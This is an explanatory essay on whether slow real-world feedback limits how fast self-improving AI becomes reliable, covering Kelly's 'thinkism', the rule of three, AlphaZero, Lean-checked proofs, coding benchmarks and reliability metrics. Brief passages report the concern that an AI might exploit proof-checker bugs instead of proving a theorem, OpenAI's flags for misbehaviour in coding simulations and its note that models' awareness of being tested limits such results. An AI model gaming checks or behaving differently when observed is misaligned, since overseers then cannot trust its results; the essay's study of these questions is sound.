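# Does slow real-world feedback limit how fast self-improving AI can become reliable?

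## The argument that waiting for results limits self-improving AI

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence means using AI systems to build or train better ones, with or without people taking part. It already happens on a large scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, though choosing what to work on remained mainly a human job. Anthropic keeps the term "recursive self-improvement" for a stage it has not reached, in which a system designs and develops its own successor autonomously. Some forecasters expect recursive self-improvement to take AI from roughly human level to far beyond it in a very short time, a period they call takeoff.

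Others doubt that the loop can run so fast. They say an AI becomes reliable by finding out what its actions lead to, and those results often take days, months or years to appear. Reliability here means how rarely a system fails, and how badly, under the conditions in which people use it. It differs from capability, since a system that can book a complicated journey may still get one booking in twenty wrong. In the published conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes his group's work on measuring the two separately. Feedback delay is the time between an action and the result that shows whether it was right. If an AI agent books a flight connection too short for any passenger to make, the mistake may come to light only on the day of the flight, three months later. Faster thinking by the agent would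 not shorten that delay.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving systems, write one turn of the loop as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Xₖ is version k of whatever the loop changes, such as the model or the software around it. Φₖ is the feedback on how that version did. Iₖ, the improver, is the mechanism that proposes changes, evaluates them and keeps some. The loop becomes recursive when it also changes the improver. Hopes for very fast progress rest mostly on I, since a better improver proposes better changes. The argument about delay concerns Φ. Until results for version k arrive, even an excellent improver can choose changes only by predicting their effects. Liu and colleagues also warn that feedback at odds with the real objective can send the loop in the wrong direction, with errors accumulating from one iteration to the next.

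### Kelly's essay and an early reply

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made an early version of the argument in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his website. He was criticizing the idea of the Singularity, in which a smarter-than-human AI makes itself smarter still and then quickly solves the remaining technical problems one after another. Kelly quotes a scenario in which such an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few more hours, and two days later receives by courier a set of proteins that assemble into a nanomachine. He sees "a confusion between intelligence and work" in this scenario. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that thinking about a problem smartly enough is all it takes to solve it.

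Kelly's main example is ageing. He argues that nobody can work out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature. People have to run experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He grants that a computer model of a cell can run much faster than a real cell, but says people must still test and prove the model at the real cell's pace.

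He also grants that a super-AI would speed up science and ask questions that no human would ask. His argument therefore supports a minimum waiting time per experiment, but his closing advice that readers can "relax" goes well beyond that. Even if each experiment requires a wait of some months, a great deal could still happen in five years.

*Think Twice* (2013) replies that a better mind might need less data and might get experimental results sooner than people are used to. It points out that some inventions came centuries after everything needed to make them was available. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first one on record flew in 1783. Perhaps, then, a better mind would need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. The paper also lists four ways to get results sooner: run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently,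 run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones to begin with. As an example of running them in parallel, it cites a laboratory robot that carries out 1,536 chemical experiments at once.

These points have force, but they bear on different quantities. Needing fewer experiments shortens the total wait if the experiments would have followed one another. Running 1,536 at once shortens the queue and leaves each reaction as slow as before. For the slow cell itself, *Think Twice* has only the suggestion that one might build chemical networks that mimic cellular processes at higher speed, and it then concedes that physical experiments will have to verify the models. The two sides therefore agree that somebody has to wait. They disagree about how many times. (Anthropic, which has every commercial reason to believe in fast progress, makes a similar concession eighteen years after Kelly: "More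 intelligence can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".)

Kelly wrote about science. To turn his point into a limit on self-improving AI, one has to put the AI's own competence where he put the ageing cell, and that takes four premises:

1. A system becomes reliable at a task when something corrects its errors, and nothing can correct an error without information about which actions were errors.
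2. For many important tasks this information arrives only with the outcome, and the outcome takes a fixed stretch of wall-clock time, meaning time as it passes in the world, however fast a computer thinks.
3. Corrections depend on one another. Fixing one fault changes how the system behaves and exposes the next, so some of the work has to happen in sequence.
4. No quicker source of information, such as a simulator or a cheap test, is a good enough stand-in for the outcome.

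If all four hold, the time a system takes to become reliable at the task is at least the feedback delay multiplied by the number of corrections that must be made one after another. Greater intelligence can reduce the number of corrections but not the delay.

Correction is not always needed. *Think Twice* observes that engineers design very large bridges by calculating from known physics and expect them to stand at the first attempt. But people had to discover and test those laws first, so in such cases earlier generations have already done the waiting. Whether the outcome is the only source of information is an empirical question, and the answer differs between a chess move and a drug. Most of the disagreement is about the other two premises, which concern how much of the correction has to happen in sequence and how good the faster substitutes for real-world results are.

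### Learning, knowing and permitting

People who make this argument often fail to separate three claims. The first is that an AI needs real outcomes to get better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) argues this for robots, saying that their feedback must stay grounded in physical outcomes and that the learned models which score a robot's behaviour need audits from outside their own training loop. The second is that people need outcomes before they can tell that the AI is reliable, whatever it has learned. The third is that regulators, customers and the public want to see results before they let a system do anything important. In Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, separates two of these claims when she summarises Narayanan's idea of a "speed limit". She says that developers have to wait for the data, and that people may also be reluctant to serve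 as guinea pigs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* adds that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce the slower pace in high-stakes uses.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A booking agent might learn its job perfectly in a simulator within days, but its makers would not know that for months. A regulator might require a year of data about a system that everyone involved already trusts. A company might release a system it knows little about.

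These claims also have different implications for takeoff. If the claim about learning is true, slow feedback limits what the AI can do. If the claim about knowledge is true, slow feedback limits only justified confidence, and a reckless developer can go ahead without that. Waiting for permission slows down only those who ask for it. Cotra worries that people with illegitimate and harmful uses won't ask, and a laboratory that uses its newest model for its own research needs little outside permission either.

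But even a reckless developer needs to know which changes help most, because inside the loop an improver proposes several changes and keeps the best. A few trials may not be enough to tell. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, notes that the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, over 20 trials each, may be only sampling noise. An improver that selects on noise won't make progress, however clever its proposals. So if the quality the developer wants to improve can be measured only after three months, the developer must either wait or select on something else and hope that the two are correlated.

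### How many clean trials show a low failure rate

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that N trials pass without a single failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. Set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the failure rate were above 3/N, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/N the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

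Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. If none of n patients die, the risk of death could still be as high as 3/n (the approximation is good for n above 30). *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact counts: 29 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 1 in 10, 299 put it below 1 in 100, and 2,995 put it below 1 in 1,000. Each tenfold improvement in reliability therefore takes about ten times as many trials to show. Small tests are weak evidence of reliability. According to *Physical AI*, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% after 20 robot trials without a failure.

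Showing that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the target, has only about a 22% chance of getting through that many trials without one. After one failure, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. If the developers respond to the failure by changing the system, they have to restart the count and wait for new results, because the old trials count only to the extent that the new system behaves like the old one.

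In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that standard statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing for software on which lives depend. They also found that models extrapolating from the decline in failures as engineers remove bugs did not solve the problem.

### How long one round takes

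A round is one cycle of acting, seeing the results and updating the system. It must finish before any cycle that depends on it can start. Its length is roughly

T ≈ u + d + N/(m × r)

where u is the time to update the system, d the feedback delay, N the number of trials, m the number of copies at work and r the number of trials that each copy runs per day.

This version of the booking agent example treats the update time as negligible. A thousand copies, each making ten bookings a day, make 30,000 bookings in 3 days. If mistakes come to light on the day of travel, 90 days after the booking, the last result arrives on day 93. Paying for 9,000 more copies would cut the booking time to 0.3 days, but the last result would still take 90.3 days to arrive, a saving of 2.7 days.

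The same increase is worth far more when results come quickly:

| Feedback delay | Round with 1,000 copies | Round with 10,000 copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.0 days | 0.3 days | 10 times |
| 1 day | 4.0 days | 1.3 days | 3.1 times |
| 90 days | 93 days | 90.3 days | 1.03 times |
| 2 years | 733 days | 730.3 days | 1.004 times |

Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. The parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how fast the whole process can go. Anthropic reports that this has happened at the company, where faster code-writing has made human code review the new bottleneck.

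The harm caused by failures also limits how many copies a company can run. If the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 30,000 bookings will ruin about thirty trips, which a company can apologise for. If each failure is a death, nobody will agree to a test on that scale, so m and r have to stay small at first, and the last term of the formula grows to match or exceed the delay.

Running more copies adds trials to a round, but the next round still can't begin until the results of the current one are in. With a thousand copies and a 90-day delay, 150,000 trials take 465 days in five rounds that depend on one another, but 105 days in a single round. How much the delay slows a system therefore depends largely on whether it needs a lot of experience, which copies can gather in parallel, or a long chain of corrections, each building on the last. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality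 of AI Self-Improvement*, finds the same thing in a mathematical model of the whole loop: extra research effort speeds up a self-amplifying process, but only up to a limit unless the delay before an improvement appears in a successor system also gets shorter.

Developers can overlap the rounds instead of waiting out the 93 days, releasing a new version of the booking agent every week while results for earlier versions are still pending. After the first three months, results also arrive every week, but each set is for a version released about three months earlier. The full results for version 1 arrive on day 93, after thirteen more versions have gone out, so version 15 is the first that can use them. By then, a fault introduced in version 1 may be present in fourteen versions. When each correction depends on the results of the previous one, developers can still make only about one every three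 months, although overlapping lets them work on several such series at once. And the faster the system changes itself, the less developers can learn about version 15 from the results for version 1.

### Why copies of one model are not independent trials

The 3/N rule holds for independent trials drawn from the conditions of real use, and *R-BED* attaches that condition to its counts. Independence is harder to achieve with copies of one model. Unlike a thousand human travel agents, who have different habits and blind spots, a thousand copies of a model share one set of learned parameters. If one copy misreads a country's transit-visa rules, nearly all of them will misread those rules whenever they come up. The developer can then receive a thousand reports of the same mistake and learn only one thing from them. When the developer measures reliability, all the variety has to come from the tasks,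 and tasks run in the same three days through the same reservation system have a lot in common. *Physical AI* raises the same concern about robot trials that share a setup or an operator, or that run continuously from one to the next.

This arithmetic can be far off when failures cluster on particular days. As an extreme case, suppose that one day in a thousand the reservation system sends out stale data, and that every booking the agent makes on such a day is wrong. The agent's long-run failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000. A three-day test has only about a 0.3% chance of including a bad day, so the developer will almost certainly see 30,000 clean bookings and conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a limit at least ten times too low. Even a million copies of the agent would not help, because they would all be working on the same three days. To be 95% sure of including a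 bad day, the test would have to run for about 3,000 days, or eight years (the rule of three again, with days in place of bookings). The developer would face this wait even if each result came back within a second, because a bad day has to occur before the test can detect its effects. The alternative is to think of such conditions in advance and stage them.

Using different systems instead of copies helps less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli found it problematic to assume that versions of the same software fail independently, even when they are programmed separately. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, independence implies that both fail together 2% of the time. Without evidence of independence, the bounds that *R-BED* uses allow anything from 0 to 10%.

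### Three replies

Those who still expect a fast takeoff have three main replies. The first is that AI can practise in a simulation of the relevant part of the world, where ninety days can pass in minutes. The second is that many copies can work in parallel on such varied tasks that one or two rounds teach what would otherwise take dozens. The third is that AI can train on tasks that are quickly and easily scored, such as code, mathematics and games, and the skill will carry over to slow ones. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects this third approach to yield high scores that do not generalise beyond the laboratory.

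## Games and mathematical proofs, where results are immediate

A system that improves in rounds should improve very quickly where results arrive at once and are never wrong. Board games gave the first clear demonstration. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Although AlphaZero is now old, its training loop is still the easiest to follow, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes it in full.

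### How AlphaZero trained

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs **p**, a probability for each move, and v, a forecast of the result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The search uses both to look ahead. DeepMind gave the program the rules and no other knowledge of the games, and the network started with random parameters, so the first games were random play. From there the loop had three steps:

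1. **Play.** The current network plays both sides. Before each move the search runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, and counts how often it tried each move. These counts become a new set of move probabilities, **π**, from which the program picks its move. Because the search has looked ahead, **π** is usually better than the **p** it began with.
2. **Score.** When the game ends, the rules fix the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
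3. **Retrain.** Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second pulls the network's first guesses towards the moves the search ranked highest, and the third keeps the parameters small. The next games use the new parameters.

In Liu and colleagues' notation, X is the network and Φ is the final score. The improver, I, is a training procedure that people wrote. The loop never changed this procedure, so the self-improvement was not recursive.

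| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Time to overtake a leading earlier program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

For each type of game, 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips generated the games and 64 second-generation chips trained the network. In chess, the system played about 1,360 games a second. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play as many games as it did in total. In the same nine hours, the network was updated 700,000 times, or about 22 times a second, and each update built on the previous one.

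How much a delay slows training depends more on the updates than on the games. Suppose every chess result had arrived a day late. During the first day, the chips would have played about 117 million games, far more than the whole training run needed, but all with moves chosen at random. The network might have learned from these games that a queen is worth having, but it could hardly have learned to withstand a strong attack, because no strong player existed yet. Each stage of training needs games by the player that the previous stage produced. If there were a hundred such stages, a one-day delay at each would stretch nine hours of training into more than three months.

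Silver and colleagues also removed a safeguard that AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had used. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version replaced the best version so far only if it won more than 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero skipped this test and always used the latest parameters. The risk was small because a bad update leads only to some poor games, and later updates can correct it.

The finished AlphaZero program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish and eight of 100 against Elmo. By the rule of three, even the record against Stockfish is consistent with a loss rate of up to about 3%. AlphaZero was far stronger than its opponents but not as reliable as an airline or a hospital would need, which was acceptable because losing a game does no harm.

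### What Lean checks

Mathematicians traditionally relied on one another to find mistakes in proofs, which could take months. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in enough detail that a computer can check it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A Lean proof has to include the steps a human author might skip with the word "clearly", so that every line follows from an axiom, a definition or an earlier result. Every proof has to pass a final check by a small program called the kernel, regardless of who or what wrote it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's users treat the kernel as the trusted part of the system.

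Mathematical proofs avoid two difficulties that the booking agent faces. A proof covers every case at once, so it doesn't need to be backed by 30,000 trials without an error. The model writing the proof also doesn't have to be reliable, because a checker rejects broken proofs. If the model produces 999 broken proofs and one sound one, the 999 waste only computing time. The booking agent's mistakes reach passengers because it has no such checker.

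### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a timeline in which the work ran from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge steered the work towards a promising analogy and recalls that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a solution in about 2035, although Mowshowitz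 adds that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean people have ever written. No referee could have read it in a reasonable time, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of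 all 175,187 files found that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

On 25 November other Anthropic staff, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks a day later. That gave it the same standing as the old version, whereas in most engineering a rewrite this drastic would restart the count of clean trials.

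An earlier result had come similarly fast. In September 2026, Claude had translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. According to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026), this took 11 days, when people had expected it to take years.

In both projects, a proof improved from one round to the next, but neither project is evidence that Claude became a better mathematician by doing the work. Scores on a fixed set of problems are more informative about the models' progress.

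### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, and the best score was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported a best score of 6.3% in the middle of that month, with most leading models at zero. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

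The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a set of 50 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 in Tier 4. The revision can't explain a rise of more than ninety points, but it shows that even expert mathematicians can make errors on questions with definite answers. Models submit FrontierMath answers as short computer programs, not as Lean proofs, so the scoring depends on people having set the problem and its answer correctly.

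The rise also took several generations of models and did not come from one closed loop. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the last of these models, credits years of research on several parts of the training process.

Problems can remain hard even with an exact evaluator. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 unsolved problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems had to settle them in Lean, without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly finished Tier 4, settled two of the problems (3%), and the other four systems settled none.

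Part of the reason may be that a model learns little from failing at problems far beyond its ability. It gets an immediate, correct rejection every time, but little indication of which attempt came closest. In self-play, the opponent is always as strong as the player, so even a beginner gets some wins to learn from. Still, the low score is better evidence of what such results cost than of what AI can eventually prove, because $300 buys a limited search and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came later, with a mathematician's guidance. Adamczewski and Bloom also relay the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that laboratories announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so nobody outside can work out the success rate.

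### What still takes people time

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to judge whether the statement is the one they had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone who types this into Lean using its standard type of natural numbers has written a false statement, because those numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed. This mistake is harmless, since no proof of a false statement will pass. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove would be worse, because a proof would pass but mean little.

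For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was the easy part, because Mathlib already contained it and experts had vetted it. Other statements take far more reading to check. The Xena blog gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that the company Axiom recently proved in Lean. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that does not state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a Lean file existed could easily have assumed so.

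Proof checkers can also have bugs. Breitner reports that AI models became very good at finding software bugs in 2026, and that people found a series of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some users worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The Lean community used con-leche, among other checkers, in November.

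Understanding a proof takes longest, and mathematicians can be certain that a theorem is true long before they can explain why. Two days after the release of the Riemann proof, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft explaining it, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove in ordinary mathematical language.

### Why the same speed may not be possible elsewhere

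Chess and formal mathematics have complete rules, so a program can work out the exact consequence of any move or logical step without observing the world. A robot simulator, by contrast, only approximates the conditions the robot will meet. Failed attempts in chess and mathematics use computing time but hurt nobody, so the program can retry as often as its owner will pay for. Passing the formal test is also the goal itself, whereas a flight booking can pass every check its makers thought of and still strand the passenger. Checkmate is a win under the rules, and once people have agreed on the statement to be proved, a proof only needs to pass the proof checker's kernel.

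Two of the four premises behind the argument from delay therefore don't hold in these domains. Outcomes don't take a fixed amount of wall-clock time, and no stand-in is needed because the real score is available immediately. Corrections still depend on one another, but 700,000 successive corrections fit into nine hours. People who accepted the whole argument and people who rejected it would have been equally likely to expect rapid progress in chess and mathematics, so that progress isn't evidence for either side. It is evidence against cruder forms of scepticism, such as the idea that a machine cannot surpass its human teachers or that a long series of corrections is inherently slow.

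In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the stronger conclusion that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. The general claim is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the claim about making AI depends on how much of AI development people can definitely test. Developers can measure within minutes whether a change makes a program run faster, but not whether a new model will book flights reliably for a year.

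Gains are uneven even between neighbouring fields, and the best model at mathematics need not be the best at programming. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on the index for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The gap is small, and since software tests also return quick results, it is little evidence about slow tasks.

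## Coding agents, where tests pass before faults appear

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Its quickest feedback comes from tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. A test suite often finishes within minutes, but its score is only a proxy for the outcome people care about, so software is less suited to rapid learning than chess. Tests cover the cases somebody thought of. Other faults appear when a colleague reads the change, customers use the program, or another programmer has to extend it a year later.

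### Passing the tests and passing review

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the code as it was before a human fixed it, then writes a patch (a set of edits). Epoch AI explains that the patched code should then pass two sets of tests, those that failed before the human fix and those that already passed.

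METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared these scores with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. It gave four maintainers from three of the projects 296 patches for 95 issues, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

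Maintainers don't always agree with one another. METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points higher on the automatic tests than in the maintainers' reviews, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

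Some of these patches were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the reported problem, even though they passed every test. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many more patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality.

METR doesn't regard the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and couldn't revise its patch in response to comments, as a human programmer normally would. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old. The gap may have been widening. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference has a standard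 error of 5.5 and shrinks to 4.1 points when METR counts only the models that were the best available when released.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests written to check one particular change may reject a different solution that also works. METR had maintainers look at failed patches for 27 issues, and only one issue had a valid patch among them.

A review takes far less than a year, so a company could collect many reviewers' judgements and train a model on them. The maintainer study therefore shows how much the tests, the fastest evaluator, miss, but does not measure how many more faults would appear after a year of use. The changes it studied were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines. A larger change has more room for faults that neither tests nor reviewers notice.

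### Reliability measured separately from accuracy

Narayanan's group at Princeton has published its attempt to measure reliability and capability separately. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
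|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool failures; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration (tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time); discrimination (successes get higher confidence than failures); Brier score, which combines the two |
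| Safety | How much harm do failures do? | Compliance with rules; severity of harm when the agent breaks one |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, neither of which is mainly about programming. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, much like the booking agent's job. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

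Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

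If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is 1 for five successes or five failures and 0.36 for four successes out of five, and it would be 0 for an even split. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task whose five results were not all the same. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, explains the correction, which raised the scores. The corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

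Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration and compliance with rules improved noticeably, but consistency and discrimination did not. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a task.

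The newest models in the final version, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, are all markedly more accurate than their predecessors, but their reliability on τ-bench improved only a little. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than the models they replaced. OpenAI reports evidence on one dimension of reliability for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, which drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. OpenAI notes that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show.

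Reliability gains look small partly because of the scale used. On the dashboard, the lowest-ranked agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability score of 0.69, and the highest-ranked has 74.6% and 0.87. The highest-ranked agent fails 70% less often than the lowest-ranked, and its reliability score is 58% closer to perfect, so the two improvements are closer in size when measured this way. Failing every time also counts as consistent, so the least accurate agent has the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15.

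*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on an earlier version of the study, gives reasons why they could be wrong. If the trend in their scores stayed linear, agents would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also grant that very high accuracy could make the other dimensions matter less, but they put the necessary level at 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes autonomous work. Five attempts per task cannot show that an agent is close to that level, because an agent that succeeds all five times could still have a failure rate of up to 45% on that task.

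The study gives only limited support to the argument from delay, because none of its twelve metrics requires a long wait. Anyone can test consistency in an afternoon by giving an agent the same task five times and comparing the results. Slow feedback therefore can't explain why consistency has barely improved. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers have deliberately worked on calibration and safety, and that consistency is either harder to improve or not yet a target. If developers have neglected it, it could improve quickly once they train for it.

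### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR's best-known measurement, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives a different impression of the same period. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates task length to the chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results.

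When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). By May 2026, nine months later, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, more than seven times as long as GPT-5's, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. When METR added Mythos to its chart, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If Mythos's 50% horizon was about 16 hours, it was roughly five times its 80% horizon, about the same ratio as for GPT-5.

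The length of task that models complete 80% of the time has been growing quickly, at about the same rate as the length they complete half the time. This is compatible with the Princeton result because METR's horizons measure accuracy, while Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics so that a rise in accuracy would not automatically raise the reliability score. A customer who mainly wants the agent to fail less often benefits from gains in either accuracy or reliability.

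Even 80% is far below what unsupervised work requires. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. A rough calculation shows how steep the decline might be. METR's curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. For any success rate s,

ln(t₅₀ / tₛ) is proportional to ln(s / (1 − s))

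where t₅₀ is the 50% horizon and tₛ the horizon at success rate s. GPT-5's two figures fix the constant. Setting s to 99% then gives a horizon of about half a minute. Nobody should rely on the exact figure, since it extends the curve well beyond the data, but it shows how little a 50% horizon of two hours says about dependable work.

The published figures also have wide margins of error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) suggests that errors in the estimated task lengths probably make 80% horizons look too short and the best models' 50% horizons too long, so the real ratio between the two may be smaller than five.

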